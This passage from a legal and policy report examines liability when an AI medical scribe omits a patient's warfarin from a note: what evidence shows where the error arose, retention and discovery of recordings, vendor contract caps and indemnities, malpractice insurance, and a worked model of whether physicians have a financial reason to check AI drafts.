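FDA took comments on the August paper until October 19, 2026. The paper is not guidance and changes no rules. Covington notes that FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that key guidance followed only years later, so a formal policy on generative AI could also be years away.

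## Which records can prove where the error arose

The signed note in the warfarin case omits the drug, and a jury may take that as evidence that the patient never mentioned it. Records from her pharmacy and the other clinic can prove that she was taking warfarin, but not that she told this physician. If the physician denies or has forgotten being told, the patient's best proof is any surviving data from the AI scribe.

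A lawyer who has the recording, the transcript, the draft and the signed note can compare them to find where the warfarin disappeared:

- If the word is not on the recording, the patient didn't say it or the microphone missed it.
- If it is on the recording but not in the transcript, the speech-recognition software made the error.
- If it is in the transcript but not in the draft, the language model left it out.
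- If it is in the draft but not in the signed note, somebody deleted it before signing.

The woman's remark is on the recording but not in the draft, so the software made the original error. The physician still had to take reasonable care over the note. The transcript would show which part of the software failed, and therefore which design change might have prevented the error.

### Who holds the evidence

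| Record | Usual holder | How long they keep it | Whom it helps in the warfarin case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Vendor, on the hospital's behalf | Often days or weeks; some tools keep none | The patient, because it proves she mentioned the drug |
| Transcript | Vendor, sometimes the hospital | Often only until sign-off | The patient, because it shows which part of the software failed |
| First draft | Vendor or hospital | No standard period | The patient against the vendor; the physician, because it shows they didn't delete the drug |
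| Edit history | Vendor or hospital | No standard period | The patient and the vendor, if the physician changed nothing |
| Opening and signing times | Hospital, in its records system | Usually years, under hospital policy | The patient and the vendor, because the physician signed within seconds |
| Software version | Vendor | No standard period | The patient, if other users of that version reported missing drugs |
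| Error reports | Vendor, with the hospital keeping any it sent | No standard period | The patient, if they mention missing drugs; the vendor, if there are none |

Medicare's rules require hospitals to keep the signed note for at least five years. No comparable rule covers the AI drafts, and vendors do not seem to publish how long they keep them. At least some vendors keep both versions for a while, as UC Davis's vendor did to calculate edit rates.

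Running the recording through the AI scribe again can't reliably recreate a lost draft, because the second draft may differ from the first. A hospital that keeps the audio but discards the draft can therefore prove what the patient said, but not what the physician saw before signing.

The software version matters because a trial may take place years after the visit, when the vendor's product could be running on a different model. An expert who tests the current product would learn little about the old one. The version record could also help the vendor, for example by showing that the hospital had switched off a medication check or delayed an update.

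### The log and the signature

Records systems log when each user opens, changes and signs a note. *Documentation Dos and Don'ts*, an article of advice for clinicians, warns that lawyers can easily retrieve these logs and that discrepancies "destroy credibility". If a physician testifies that they reviewed a draft carefully, a log showing that they signed it four seconds after opening it would undermine their testimony. The log would also expose a physician who quietly added warfarin to the note after hearing about the bleeding.

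The time a draft stayed open is better evidence when it is very short than when it is long. Nobody can read a full page in four seconds, but a draft open for ten minutes may have sat on the screen while the physician took a phone call. The physician in the warfarin case might also say that they had already read the draft in the vendor's phone app, so the patient's lawyer should ask for the vendor's log as well as the hospital's.

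### How soon recordings disappear

Audio is the best evidence of what the patient said, but it is often the first record to be deleted. A speaker quoted by the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons (AAOS) said in 2026 that no legal requirement sets how long these recordings should be kept. Health systems often have policies to delete audio and transcripts quickly, according to a report in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient group's summary of an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that most US hospitals delete transcripts once the note is final, mainly because they fear malpractice liability.

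Audio retention varies between tools. OLVG in Amsterdam keeps its audio for a week. The tool that the Permanente Medical Group tried kept no audio, according to Parsons Behle's *Using AI to Enhance Clinical Documentation*.

The lawsuits over consent suggest that patients and clinicians often don't know what happens to a recording. Glacis' *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*, a company's summary of the suit, says staff allegedly told a patient that the audio would stay on the vendor's servers for about 30 days and that they could not remove it at once. Fisher Phillips' *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings* adds an allegation that the vendor's own personnel could access the data. Mental health providers at Kaiser Permanente were similarly unsure, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026). The consent process for Kaiser's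 scribe did not explain how long recordings are kept or where they go, partly because nobody had told the providers.

A vendor may also keep a copy of the recording to improve its products, as the plaintiffs in the Dayton Children's Hospital case allege. *AI Scribes Pose Liability Risks*, an article by the malpractice insurer MICA, reports that patients make a similar allegation against Heartland Dental, which supports dental offices, and its phone provider. If these allegations are true, a lawyer who hears that a hospital has deleted its recording should still ask the vendor for a copy.

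A few days' difference in when the audio is deleted can determine whether the woman on warfarin has any proof. Suppose she received the antibiotic six days after her first visit and bled five days later. If the audio from that first visit were kept for only a week, it would have been deleted four days before anyone knew it mattered. If it were kept for 30 days, she or the hospital would still have 19 days to save it.

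Anyone who reasonably expects a lawsuit generally has a duty to preserve relevant evidence, even if they would normally delete it. A hospital should probably expect a lawsuit if it treats a serious bleed caused by a drug interaction and learns that its clinicians missed the warfarin. It would also need to tell the vendor to preserve its records, since the vendor's servers might otherwise keep deleting them automatically. The patient's lawyer can remove any doubt about whether to expect a lawsuit by writing to both the hospital and the vendor.

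Courts can punish a party that destroys evidence after this duty begins. In federal court, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, but only if that party meant to deprive the other side of it. State courts, which hear most malpractice cases, have their own rules. Routine deletion before anyone could expect a claim is usually lawful, so under a one-week policy the patient would probably lose her recording without the hospital facing any penalty.

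### *Raphael v. Mantei*

A patient might try to avoid this problem by asking for the recording straight after the visit, but the Washington ruling suggests that a clinic can sometimes refuse. According to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?*, Gail Renee Raphael wanted the audio of her last visit with her primary care doctor, a telehealth appointment in March 2026. The Vancouver Clinic's scribe, Microsoft's DAX, had recorded it. Her case went to Clark County Superior Court, a trial court, and the AMA and the state's medical and hospital associations filed a friend-of-the-court brief.

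Washington law generally entitles patients to copies of their health information, but *RCW 70.02.090* (2023) lists exceptions. One lets a provider withhold information that it compiled and uses "solely" for litigation, quality assurance, peer review or administrative purposes. The judge put the audio in the administrative category and, as Henry reports, likened it to handwritten notes.

A patient who suspects that the chart omits something needs the recording of the visit, because it includes what the doctor missed. Handwritten notes include only what the doctor chose to write down. A doctor who throws those notes away after writing up the chart has not destroyed the medical record, but deleting a recording is only partly comparable.

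Future patients could also rely on the word "solely" to argue for access to the recording. The clinic records the visit to write a note that clinicians will use in treatment, so the purpose is hard to describe as purely administrative. The argument is stronger if the physician replays the audio to check a dose, because the physician is then using the recording for the patient's care. A clinic that encourages its physicians to verify drafts against the audio may therefore weaken its grounds for withholding it.

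The law's purpose supports the same conclusion. In *Chapter 70.02 RCW* (2023), which contains the exception, the Washington State Legislature found that patients need access to their information partly so that they can correct inaccurate or incomplete records. A patient who spots a missing drug can still ask the clinic to amend the note, and the clinic must respond within ten days. If it refuses, she can add a statement of disagreement to her record, but she may have no recording to support it.

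The ruling binds no other court and interprets one state's statute, which allows a clinic to refuse but doesn't require it to. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, gives patients a separate right to records that providers use to make decisions about them, and lawyers could argue either way about whether scribe audio qualifies. It is unclear whether Raphael appealed. A one-sentence summary of the ruling from November 17, in The Doctors Company's *Documentation/EHR/Patient Records Resources*, mentions no appeal.

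### Why discovery is different

Despite the ruling, a Washington patient who sues for malpractice might still get the audio through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant evidence from the other and from outsiders such as a vendor. Discovery can include records that fall outside a patient's right of access, which applies whether or not she has a legal claim and covers only the records a statute has specified in advance.

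Washington's law treats the two separately. A lawyer who wants health information through discovery must give the provider and the patient at least 14 days' notice. The provider must then hand over the information unless a court issues a protective order. The discovery provision has no exception for administrative records.

Discovery also covers evidence a patient couldn't get by requesting her chart, such as the vendor's error reports about other people's visits. But many states protect hospitals' internal quality reviews from discovery, so a hospital might be able to withhold its audits of the scribe. A vendor may object that its records contain trade secrets, though a judge can often resolve this by restricting who sees them.

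The main weakness of discovery is that it normally begins only after the patient has sued, when the recording may no longer exist. Many states also require an expert's support before a malpractice case can start or get far, and the patient may need the recording to persuade an expert that the physician ever heard about the warfarin.

Washington's statute may offer a way around this. A provider must keep existing health information while a patient's request for a copy is pending, and for at least a year after receiving her written authorization to disclose it. The exception the judge applied covers only "health care information", so a clinic that relies on it can hardly deny that the audio is health information. A patient who asked in time could therefore argue that the clinic had to keep the recording while her request was pending, even if it could refuse her a copy. But few patients would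 ask within a week if they didn't yet know anything had gone wrong.

### The dispute over deletion

The first argument for deleting recordings early is privacy. A recording may include a patient's drug use, a family secret or a remark by a relative who happened to be in the room, and most of it will never matter to anyone's care. Early deletion also leaves less audio for cybercriminals to steal, and MICA warns that platforms holding recordings and draft notes are extremely attractive to them.

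Deleting recordings can also protect defendants. MICA tells clinicians that there are "some conversations you would rather not have a record of" if a lawsuit follows. If recordings were kept, patients' lawyers could compare them with every signed note, including notes whose errors had nothing to do with the injury. They could also play a jury the one remark that a tired physician failed to follow up.

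But MICA also asks practices to check whether they can retrieve recordings to defend against lawsuits and medical board complaints, and whether the vendor's retention period matches the time limit for suing. That limit is often two years or more, longer than the 30-day retention period alleged in the Sharp case.

A clinician can lose a defense if there is no recording. If the visit with the colleague who prescribed the antibiotic was recorded too, the audio might contain the colleague asking, "Are you taking anything else?" and the patient answering no. The note may omit this exchange, because scribes leave out questions as well as drugs. The recording would give the colleague an excellent defense, but without it the jury has to choose between two people's memories of a short conversation.

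The same deletion policy would help the first physician, whose recording proves that the patient mentioned warfarin. A hospital that employs both physicians must set its policy before it knows which recording will matter. It cannot safely keep only the favorable recordings, because a jury that learned of this would probably assume that the deleted ones were unfavorable.

When the error is an omission, deleting the recording probably favors defendants more often than patients, because the patient has to prove her case and the incomplete note supports the other side. The effect is less predictable when the error is a fabrication. According to Glacis, the Sharp complaint alleges that the scribe inserted statements into charts saying patients had agreed to be recorded when nobody had asked them. A false line saying that a physician had warned a patient about bleeding could also mislead a jury,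 and the recording might be the only way to disprove it.

One compromise is to keep transcripts but remove anything that identifies the patient. According to *Med Op-Ed*, a digest of medical commentary, the *New England Journal of Medicine* article suggests that this could reduce the legal risk while preserving transcripts for research. Researchers could still study how often drafts omit drugs, but the woman on warfarin could not use the transcripts in court because nobody could show which one was hers.

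## How contracts and insurance divide the bill

Suppose the records show that the AI scribe left out the warfarin and the physician signed the note within seconds. A jury can divide the fault between the hospital and the vendor, but who finally pays may depend on their contract. Under several vendors' published terms, a hospital can usually recover no more than a year's subscription fees from the vendor, however badly the error hurt the patient. The patient never signed that contract, so it usually doesn't limit what she can claim directly from the vendor.

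### What the vendors' terms require

Microsoft's product terms for its AI scribe, Dragon Copilot, require the customer to ensure that the clinician who signs the record reviews all output "for accuracy and completeness" before anyone uses it in care. That clinician must also take clinical responsibility for the note. In a separate disclaimer, Microsoft does not guarantee the output's accuracy and rejects liability for damages from relying on it. The product terms set no limit on liability, but they supplement a general customer agreement that does. A clause from that agreement, posted on the contract database Law Insider, limits Microsoft's liability for a subscription product to what the customer paid for it in the 12 months before the incident.

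In an older version of its terms, Nuance (2023), the Microsoft subsidiary that developed DAX, more bluntly called speech recognition and the extraction of medical facts "statistical processes that are inherently inaccurate." The terms gave the customer and its clinicians "sole responsibility" for finding and correcting the errors.

Heidi Health sells its scribe to individual clinicians and to institutions on different terms. The *Heidi Terms of Use* (2026), for individuals, offers the product "as is" and makes the clinician responsible for checking its accuracy, including by manual review. The company's *Master Services Agreement* (2026), for institutions, also leaves the checking to users. When features act inside the records system, the customer must approve any action before it changes a chart, an order or a prescription.

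Abridge, another large scribe company, limited its liability to $1,000 in its December 2022 terms for clinicians, which may have changed since. ScribeBerry, a small vendor, accepts no liability for any loss from using its app.

| Terms | Most the vendor owes its customer | Who promises to cover whose losses |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Dragon Copilot | Fees for the previous 12 months, under the general agreement | No promise in the product terms |
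| Nuance, DAX Copilot, 2023 | Fees for the previous year | Nuance covers intellectual property claims only |
| Heidi Health, individuals | Fees for the contract year | Clinician covers Heidi for patient claims over the clinician's conduct, even if Heidi was also negligent |
| Heidi Health, institutions | Fees for the previous 12 months, with exceptions | Customer covers Heidi for patient claims over the customer's conduct, except to the extent Heidi was negligent; Heidi covers intellectual property claims only |
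| Abridge, clinicians, 2022 | $1,000 | Clinician covers Abridge for claims arising from a breach of the terms |

These review duties give the vendor a contract argument in addition to its argument about fault. When the physician in the warfarin case signed a draft without reading it, the hospital probably breached both its contract with the vendor and its duty to the patient.

### Indemnities for patient claims

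An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses. David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, told Medical Economics that physicians should ask a vendor before buying whether it will pay for their defense if a patient is injured. In their indemnity terms, Nuance and Heidi promise to defend customers against claims that the software infringes a patent or copyright, but not against claims that a patient was injured, for example because the software left a drug out of a note.

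Heidi's terms for individuals, by contrast, may make the clinician cover the vendor's liability. Suppose a physician with a small practice uses the scribe, and a court orders the vendor to pay a patient $600,000 for careless design. The vendor could ask the physician to reimburse it, because the indemnity's exception mentions unlawful conduct and willful misconduct but not negligence. The physician could reasonably reply that the indemnity concerns the physician's own acts and omissions, that "unlawful" might include negligence, and that many courts require very clear wording before they make one party pay for another's carelessness. But the physician would have to win that argument after paying their own share to the patient.

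The institutional version is fairer because it excludes losses to the extent that Heidi's negligence caused them, but it still leaves a gap for strict liability. If a jury found the design defective without finding Heidi negligent, Heidi could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply and that the hospital must cover the whole claim. The hospital would answer that a design defect is not an "act or omission of Customer".

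The liability cap in that agreement applies to both parties but doesn't cover their indemnity obligations. The hospital's indemnity for patient claims therefore has no upper limit, while the vendor's ordinary liability to the hospital for a defective note is usually limited to a year's fees. The cap doesn't apply if the vendor was grossly negligent.

Silvertooth (2026), a psychiatrist who has served on Texas Medical Board expert panels, describes such terms as deliberate in *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor*. Silvertooth argues that a clinician who receives a finished note to sign takes on "a reviewer's liability without the conditions a real reviewer would have", such as enough time to compare the note with the records. That fairly describes the contract's effect on the clinician, but the title overstates the vendor's protection, because a disclaimer doesn't stop the patient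 from suing the vendor.

Large buyers can also negotiate the published terms. A health system spending millions of dollars a year can ask for a higher liability cap on claims involving bodily injury, an indemnity for software defects and a minimum level of insurance. A solo physician who accepts the terms online usually can't negotiate any of these.

### Terms that affect testing and proof

Contracts can also make it harder for a hospital to show that the vendor was at fault. Nuance's 2023 terms required customers to test the software in realistic conditions before using it, but prohibited them from releasing benchmark results to a third party. Abridge's terms for clinicians had a similar ban. PointClickCare, which sells software to nursing homes, has one in the *Addendum to MSA* (2026) for its ambient scribe. A hospital that found its scribe was leaving blood thinners out of notes might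 therefore need the vendor's permission to share its figures with another hospital.

Nuance also claimed ownership of the transcripts and draft notes, and its service did not include copies of the recordings. A hospital under those terms might have to demand the evidence through a lawsuit, even though its own physician made the recording.

Some terms help patients indirectly. Heidi requires individual clinicians to immediately report any incident that has harmed or could harm a patient. Like the earlier complaint in *Lowe*, a report about a drug missing from a note could show that the company knew of the danger.

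### Why the contract doesn't bind the patient

A contract generally binds only the people and companies that agree to it. The hospital can give up its own right to recover more than $60,000 from the vendor, but that doesn't limit the patient's rights. Abridge's terms exclude some kinds of liability to "any third party", but that exclusion has little force against a patient who never accepted the terms.

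Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, too, a seller's disclaimers and a buyer's waivers don't defeat an otherwise valid claim for physical injury from a new product. Like the older hold-harmless clauses in contracts for records software, they affect which defendants pay.

A patient could sign away some of her rights. A clinic might add a clause to its recording consent form that releases the vendor from liability, or it might require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a jury. Courts often enforce arbitration agreements, but they are much more suspicious of advance releases for negligent medical care. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce one in *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963). Courts might be more willing to enforce a release that protected only a software vendor, but a patient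 could argue that she had no real choice if she needed to see the doctor that day.

### A $2,000,000 verdict

The following example uses invented numbers. The jury awards the woman on warfarin $2,000,000. It assigns 50% of the fault to the physician who signed the note, 20% to the hospital for its own negligence and 30% to the vendor. It assigns none to the colleague or the patient. The hospital employs the physician and pays the physician's share. Nobody has settled, no damages cap applies, and the hospital and vendor can both pay. The example excludes legal costs and interest.

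Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The hospital pays $1,400,000 ($1,000,000 for the physician and $400,000 for itself), and the vendor pays $600,000. Their contract doesn't change these amounts unless one tries to recover money from the other.

Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full award from any defendant. She might choose the hospital because it is local, solvent and well insured. The hospital would then pay $2,000,000 and seek repayment of the vendor's $600,000 share through a claim called contribution.

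Suppose the hospital paid $60,000 for the scribe over the previous year and its contract caps the vendor's liability at that amount. If the cap applies to contribution claims, the hospital gets back $60,000 instead of $600,000 and ends up paying $1,940,000.

| Rule | Hospital finally pays | Vendor finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $1,400,000 | $600,000 |
| Joint and several, hospital pays first, no contract cap | $1,400,000 | $600,000 |
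| Joint and several, hospital pays first, $60,000 contract cap | $1,940,000 | $60,000 |

The patient receives $2,000,000 in every row. The jury assigned the vendor 30% of the fault, but in the last row the vendor pays 3% of the award.

That result depends on whom the patient chooses to collect from. If she collects $600,000 from the vendor and the rest from the hospital, the cap never applies. She has little reason to care which of them bears the loss, so who bears $540,000 of it could depend on which company is easier for her to collect from.

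The hospital might also persuade a court that the cap doesn't apply. A defendant who has paid more than its share has a right to contribution under the law rather than the contract, so a cap that covers only claims for breach of contract might not limit it. Nuance's cap was broad, covering negligence, strict liability and any claim arising from the transaction. Heidi's institutional agreement preserves any liability that the law doesn't allow it to limit, and lists death or personal injury caused by negligence as an example. English law prohibits businesses from excluding that liability. US states generally give two companies more freedom to divide such losses, so an American hospital might gain little from Heidi's wording.

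A vendor could even argue that the hospital should recover nothing. Nuance and Heidi both exclude "consequential" damages, which are losses that follow indirectly from a breach. The vendor would argue that a payment to an injured patient is such a loss. The hospital would reply that a patient's injury is the most direct result of a dangerous medical note. If the vendor won, the hospital would bear the full $2,000,000.

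Many states mix the two rules. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the full award only if its share of the fault is more than 50%, so this vendor would owe the patient no more than $600,000. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but each owes only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering.

### How settlements and damages caps change the result

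Defendants often settle before anyone apportions fault. Suppose the vendor settles with the patient for $200,000 before trial, and the jury then reaches the same verdict under joint and several liability. Some states subtract the settlement from the award, so the hospital owes $1,800,000. The hospital usually can't seek contribution from a defendant that settled in good faith. Other states subtract the settling defendant's share of the damages, which is $600,000 here, so the hospital owes $1,400,000. The patient then receives only $1,600,000 in total, because she settled the vendor's share for $200,000.

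Damages caps usually help the hospital more than the vendor. Suppose $1,200,000 of the verdict is for economic losses and $800,000 is for pain and suffering, and the state limits what health care providers owe for pain and suffering to $250,000 in total. Under several liability, the hospital and physician would together owe 70% of each part, or $840,000 and $560,000. If the court applies the cap after dividing the fault, it cuts the $560,000 to $250,000. The hospital then pays $1,090,000 instead of $1,400,000. The vendor is not a health care provider, so it still pays $600,000, and the patient receives $1,690,000.

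### What malpractice insurers tell clinicians

Insurers gave consistent advice in 2025 and 2026. Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company told Medical Economics in 2025 that physicians face the most risk because they sign the record and make the clinical decision.

TMLT's *Using AI medical scribes* calls physician review "imperative" and asks how safe it is to apply signatures automatically to AI-generated text. The Doctors Company's *AI Scribe Risk Mitigation Checklist for Practices and Clinicians* (2026) divides precautions between the organization and the practitioner. Its introduction stresses recent class actions over recording without meaningful consent.

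This advice is meant to prevent claims and doesn't determine what a policy covers. A malpractice policy typically covers injuries caused by the physician's professional services. Writing a chart is part of those services, so an ordinary policy would probably cover the warfarin claim even though software drafted the note. Careless review wouldn't normally void the cover, because malpractice insurance exists to pay for carelessness. Being insured may also weaken a clinician's financial reason to check the note.

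An exclusion for AI would change that, though insurers have moved fastest on exclusions in other kinds of policy. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced optional wording that lets insurers exclude injuries arising from generative AI in general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has drafted a broad AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors outside medicine. These exclusions do not change a physician's malpractice policy, but a malpractice insurer could adopt similar wording at renewal. A physician should ask the insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers notes drafted by an AI scribe.

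Two older restrictions on coverage already matter. Many malpractice policies exclude liability that the physician accepted by contract and would not otherwise have had. A physician who agreed to indemnify a vendor for the vendor's own negligence might therefore have to pay without insurance. Policies also cap payments, commonly at $1,000,000 per claim for a physician. That would exactly cover the physician's share in the example, but a physician who owned the practice and had to pay the full award under joint and several liability could be $1,000,000 short.

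Patients who bring claims over consent to recording often allege a breach of privacy and no physical injury, so cyber insurance may be more relevant than malpractice cover.

If the hospital's insurer pays the $2,000,000, it can usually bring the hospital's contribution claim against the vendor. The insurer would be bound by the same limits as the hospital, including the $60,000 cap, so it has a good reason to read the scribe contract before the hospital signs it.

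### What cover vendors carry

Software companies commonly buy technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers customers' financial losses when a product fails but often excludes bodily injury. General liability insurance covers bodily injury, but it may exclude professional services and, with the new wording, anything generative AI produces. A vendor could hold both policies and still have no cover for the woman's bleeding, unless it bought insurance designed for health technology.

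Insurers have begun to offer specialist cover for AI failures. In 2025 Armilla, an insurance startup, launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Before relying on such a policy, a hospital should check that it covers injuries to patients, not just refunds for poor performance.

If the vendor in the example has no insurance and few assets, the patient loses whatever part of the $600,000 it can't pay under several liability. Under joint and several liability, she collects that part from the hospital, which is left with a contribution claim the vendor can't pay. Even a generous indemnity from the vendor would be worth little to the hospital, so the vendor's insurance can matter as much as the indemnity.

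### Digital Diagnostics

At least one medical AI company has accepted liability for its product's mistakes. Digital Diagnostics makes software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, and gives a screening result without any clinician interpreting the image. The FDA authorized the system, then called IDx-DR, in 2018. The company has said that it takes responsibility for the system's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance.

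The company could hardly have argued that a clinician would catch the errors. Clinics use the system because they have no eye specialist on hand, and a family doctor usually can't tell from the photograph whether the result is right. A scribe vendor would say its position is different because the physician was in the room and can correct the draft.

The risk is also easier for Digital Diagnostics to price. Its software checks for one disease. In the trial behind its authorization, it detected about 87% of patients who had the disease at the level it looks for and correctly cleared about 91% of those who did not. An insurer can use these figures to estimate how many cases the software will miss. An AI scribe can make thousands of different mistakes, from a misspelled street name to a missing blood thinner, and the harm depends on what later clinicians do with the note.

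A scribe vendor could still accept liability for a narrower failure. It might promise to cover losses when its draft omits a blood thinner named in the transcript and doesn't alert the physician. The vendor could count those failures in its own data, and an insurer could price them. That promise would cover the omission in the warfarin case if the speech-recognition software had transcribed the drug's name correctly.

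## Whether liability gives anyone a reason to check

Malpractice liability compensates injured patients, and it should also make clinicians more careful, because careless ones expect to pay damages. But insurance covers most awards, and many injured patients never sue. A small model shows how little of the value of checking a note may go to the clinician who checks it.

### What one check is worth

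Verification is worth its cost to society when

p × q × h × L > c

- p is the chance that the draft contains a serious error.
- q is the chance that review catches it.
- h is the chance that an uncaught error injures the patient.
- L is the loss if it does.
- c is the cost of the review.

The formula resembles Judge Learned Hand's in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a person is negligent for skipping a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

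Suppose that 2% of drafts contain a serious error, review catches 60% of them, and 0.2% of uncaught errors cause an injury, with an average loss of $500,000. About one check in 42,000 then prevents an injury, so the average check prevents $12 in losses. If a check takes two minutes of a physician's time at $180 an hour, it costs $6. Checking therefore saves society twice what it costs, and a physician who skips it is negligent under Hand's test.

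Two more factors reduce the physician's own financial gain: k, the chance that an injured patient brings a claim, and s, the share of the loss that insurance doesn't cover. If k is 3% and s is 5%, the $12 falls to about 2 cents.

A physician who signs 20 notes a day on 220 days a year signs 4,400. Checking them all would cost $26,400 in time and prevent $52,800 in losses, but it would save the physician only $79.

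### Changing the inputs

These values are illustrative, and research can replace only some of them. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Value of a check to society | Physician's financial gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12.00 | 1.8 cents |
| p = 5.3%, the rate of serious errors at UC Davis | $31.80 | 4.8 cents |
| q = 25%, the low end in the experiment with drafted messages | $5.00 | 0.8 cents |
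| h = 0.02%, a tenth of the starting value | $1.20 | 0.2 cents |
| L = $2,000,000, the verdict in the earlier example | $48.00 | 7.2 cents |
| k = 30% | $12.00 | 18 cents |
| s = 100%, no insurance | $12.00 | 36 cents |

The value of p depends on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues found a verified failure in 28% to 97% of sampled notes, depending on the standard. Using 97% without changing h would make each check worth $582, which is far too high because a stricter reviewer also counts failures that are less likely to hurt anyone. Estimates of p and h have to use the same definition of an error.

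With the other starting values unchanged, checking is worth $6 only if review catches at least 30% of serious errors. The experiment with drafted messages implied a catch rate of 25% to 35%. *For the record*, a review of research on AI documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, which implies a catch rate of about 88%. But those errors were mostly wrong words, not omissions, so reading every line may be poor value if omissions cause most of the harm.

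Estimates of the cost vary just as widely. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* calculates that reading 248 short AI notes would take 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds each, which would cost $2.25 a note at the same hourly rate. In simulations covered by *For the record*, clinicians averaged 4.5 minutes editing each draft. That would cost $13.50, more than the check is worth in the model, though some of the editing was probably for style.

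No study appears to have measured h for AI scribes, so nobody can say with confidence that checking every note is worth the cost. If h were 0.1% instead of 0.2%, checking would only break even.

The conclusion about the physician's own finances is much more secure. For the physician to gain $6 from a check worth $12, k times s would have to be 50%. Even an uninsured physician would need to expect claims from half of all injured patients. The model also overstates the physician's gain by assuming that every claim pays in full. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) cites data showing that 31% of US physicians have ever been sued and that over 70% of these suits led to no payment. If only 30% of claims paid, the physician's gain would fall to about half a cent.

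### What insurance doesn't cover

When an insurer pays the award, the physician still bears the lawsuit's other harms. Courtemanche and Garuccio list stress, damage to reputation and the time a case takes, and a medical board may also investigate.

They still depend on a claim. With the starting values, one check in about 1.4 million prevents a lawsuit. A physician who checked every note, at 4,400 notes a year, would prevent one lawsuit in roughly 300 years. At that rate, a physician who would pay $100,000 to avoid being sued gains another 7 cents per check, and one who would pay $1 million gains 72 cents.

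Professional conscience is a stronger motive than liability because it doesn't depend on the patient suing. Checking every note would prevent about one injury every nine and a half years. A physician who would give up $250,000 to avoid injuring a patient has enough reason to spend $6 a note on checking, even without liability.

But a physician who never checks could also go nine years without injuring anyone through a missed error, and would probably take those years as evidence that the drafts are safe. When a missed error does injure someone, the physician who signed the note may never hear about it. In the warfarin case, for example, the patient bled after a colleague's prescription.

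The model assumes that physicians know their risk of liability. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, a 2020 editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), notes that physicians' understanding of malpractice law tends to be incomplete and doesn't match their actual exposure. Some physicians at UC Davis proofread very carefully because they feared lawsuits, although the expected financial loss on any one note was probably tiny. Exaggerated fear can make physicians check notes when the actual risk would not. But policymakers can't rely on that fear, because physicians who don't know their exposure may not notice when a legislature changes it.

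### Would checking every note use up the time saved?

Many clinicians use an AI scribe to save time, and checking its notes takes up some of the time saved. In the UCLA trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, physicians with the faster of two scribes spent 41 seconds less on each note than before. The control group also got 18 seconds faster per note, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, so the scribe seems to have saved only about 23 seconds. The other scribe made no significant difference.

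Physicians used the faster scribe in 29.5% of visits. If the 23-second average saving covers all their notes, scribed or not, the saving on each scribed note may have been closer to 80 seconds. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found a similar saving of 73 seconds per encounter. Reading a 444-word draft takes about 110 seconds, which is longer than either saving.

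The measured times already include whatever review the clinicians did, so simply subtracting 110 seconds from these savings would count that review twice. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026), observers sat in on 169 consultations with nine experienced users in Singapore. Documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, but the total time per patient did not change significantly. The documentation time included reviewing and editing the draft, but the observers didn't time the review separately.

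Reading 20 drafts takes 37 minutes, which is more than the daily time saved by scribes in two studies. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a study of more than 1,800 scribe users at five US hospitals, who spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation than clinicians without scribes. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* covers a randomized trial in which scribes saved 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes.

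A physician who now signs drafts unread would therefore probably lose more time by starting to read them all than the average user saves, while one who already reads every draft would lose none. The studies average both groups together, so they can't show how much of the reported saving comes from skipped review.

When clinicians do review drafts in full, good drafts may save little time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians tested AI-drafted reports about patients with chronic diseases. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work, but their review took no less time because they still had to verify everything. The paper calls this an "accountability paradox". The study was small and looked at a different kind of document, but a physician who signs a visit note has the same responsibility.

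A scribe can be worth using even if it saves no time. Burnout scores in the UCLA trial improved by about 7% compared with the control group. Researchers on the five-hospital study doubted that saving 16 minutes a day could fully explain the reductions in burnout that others had reported. Some clinicians may find correcting a draft less tiring than writing a note.

A shorter check might preserve most of the time saved. Suppose a physician spent 15 seconds before opening the draft recalling any new drugs, allergies and changes of plan, and then looked for those items. This would cost 75 cents a note and take five minutes a day. With the other starting values unchanged, it would be worth as much as a full reading, after costs, if it caught 34% of serious errors, compared with 60% for the full reading. It might catch a larger share of omissions, since the physician would recall the facts before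 the draft could influence their memory. Nobody appears to have tested such a check on AI-drafted notes.

### What the hospital gains

A large hospital often insures itself, at least up to some limit, so its s may be close to 100%. That raises its financial gain from each check from 2 cents to 36 cents, far less than the $6 it would pay for the physician's time. Fear of lawsuits alone would not persuade this hospital to lengthen appointments so that physicians could read every draft.

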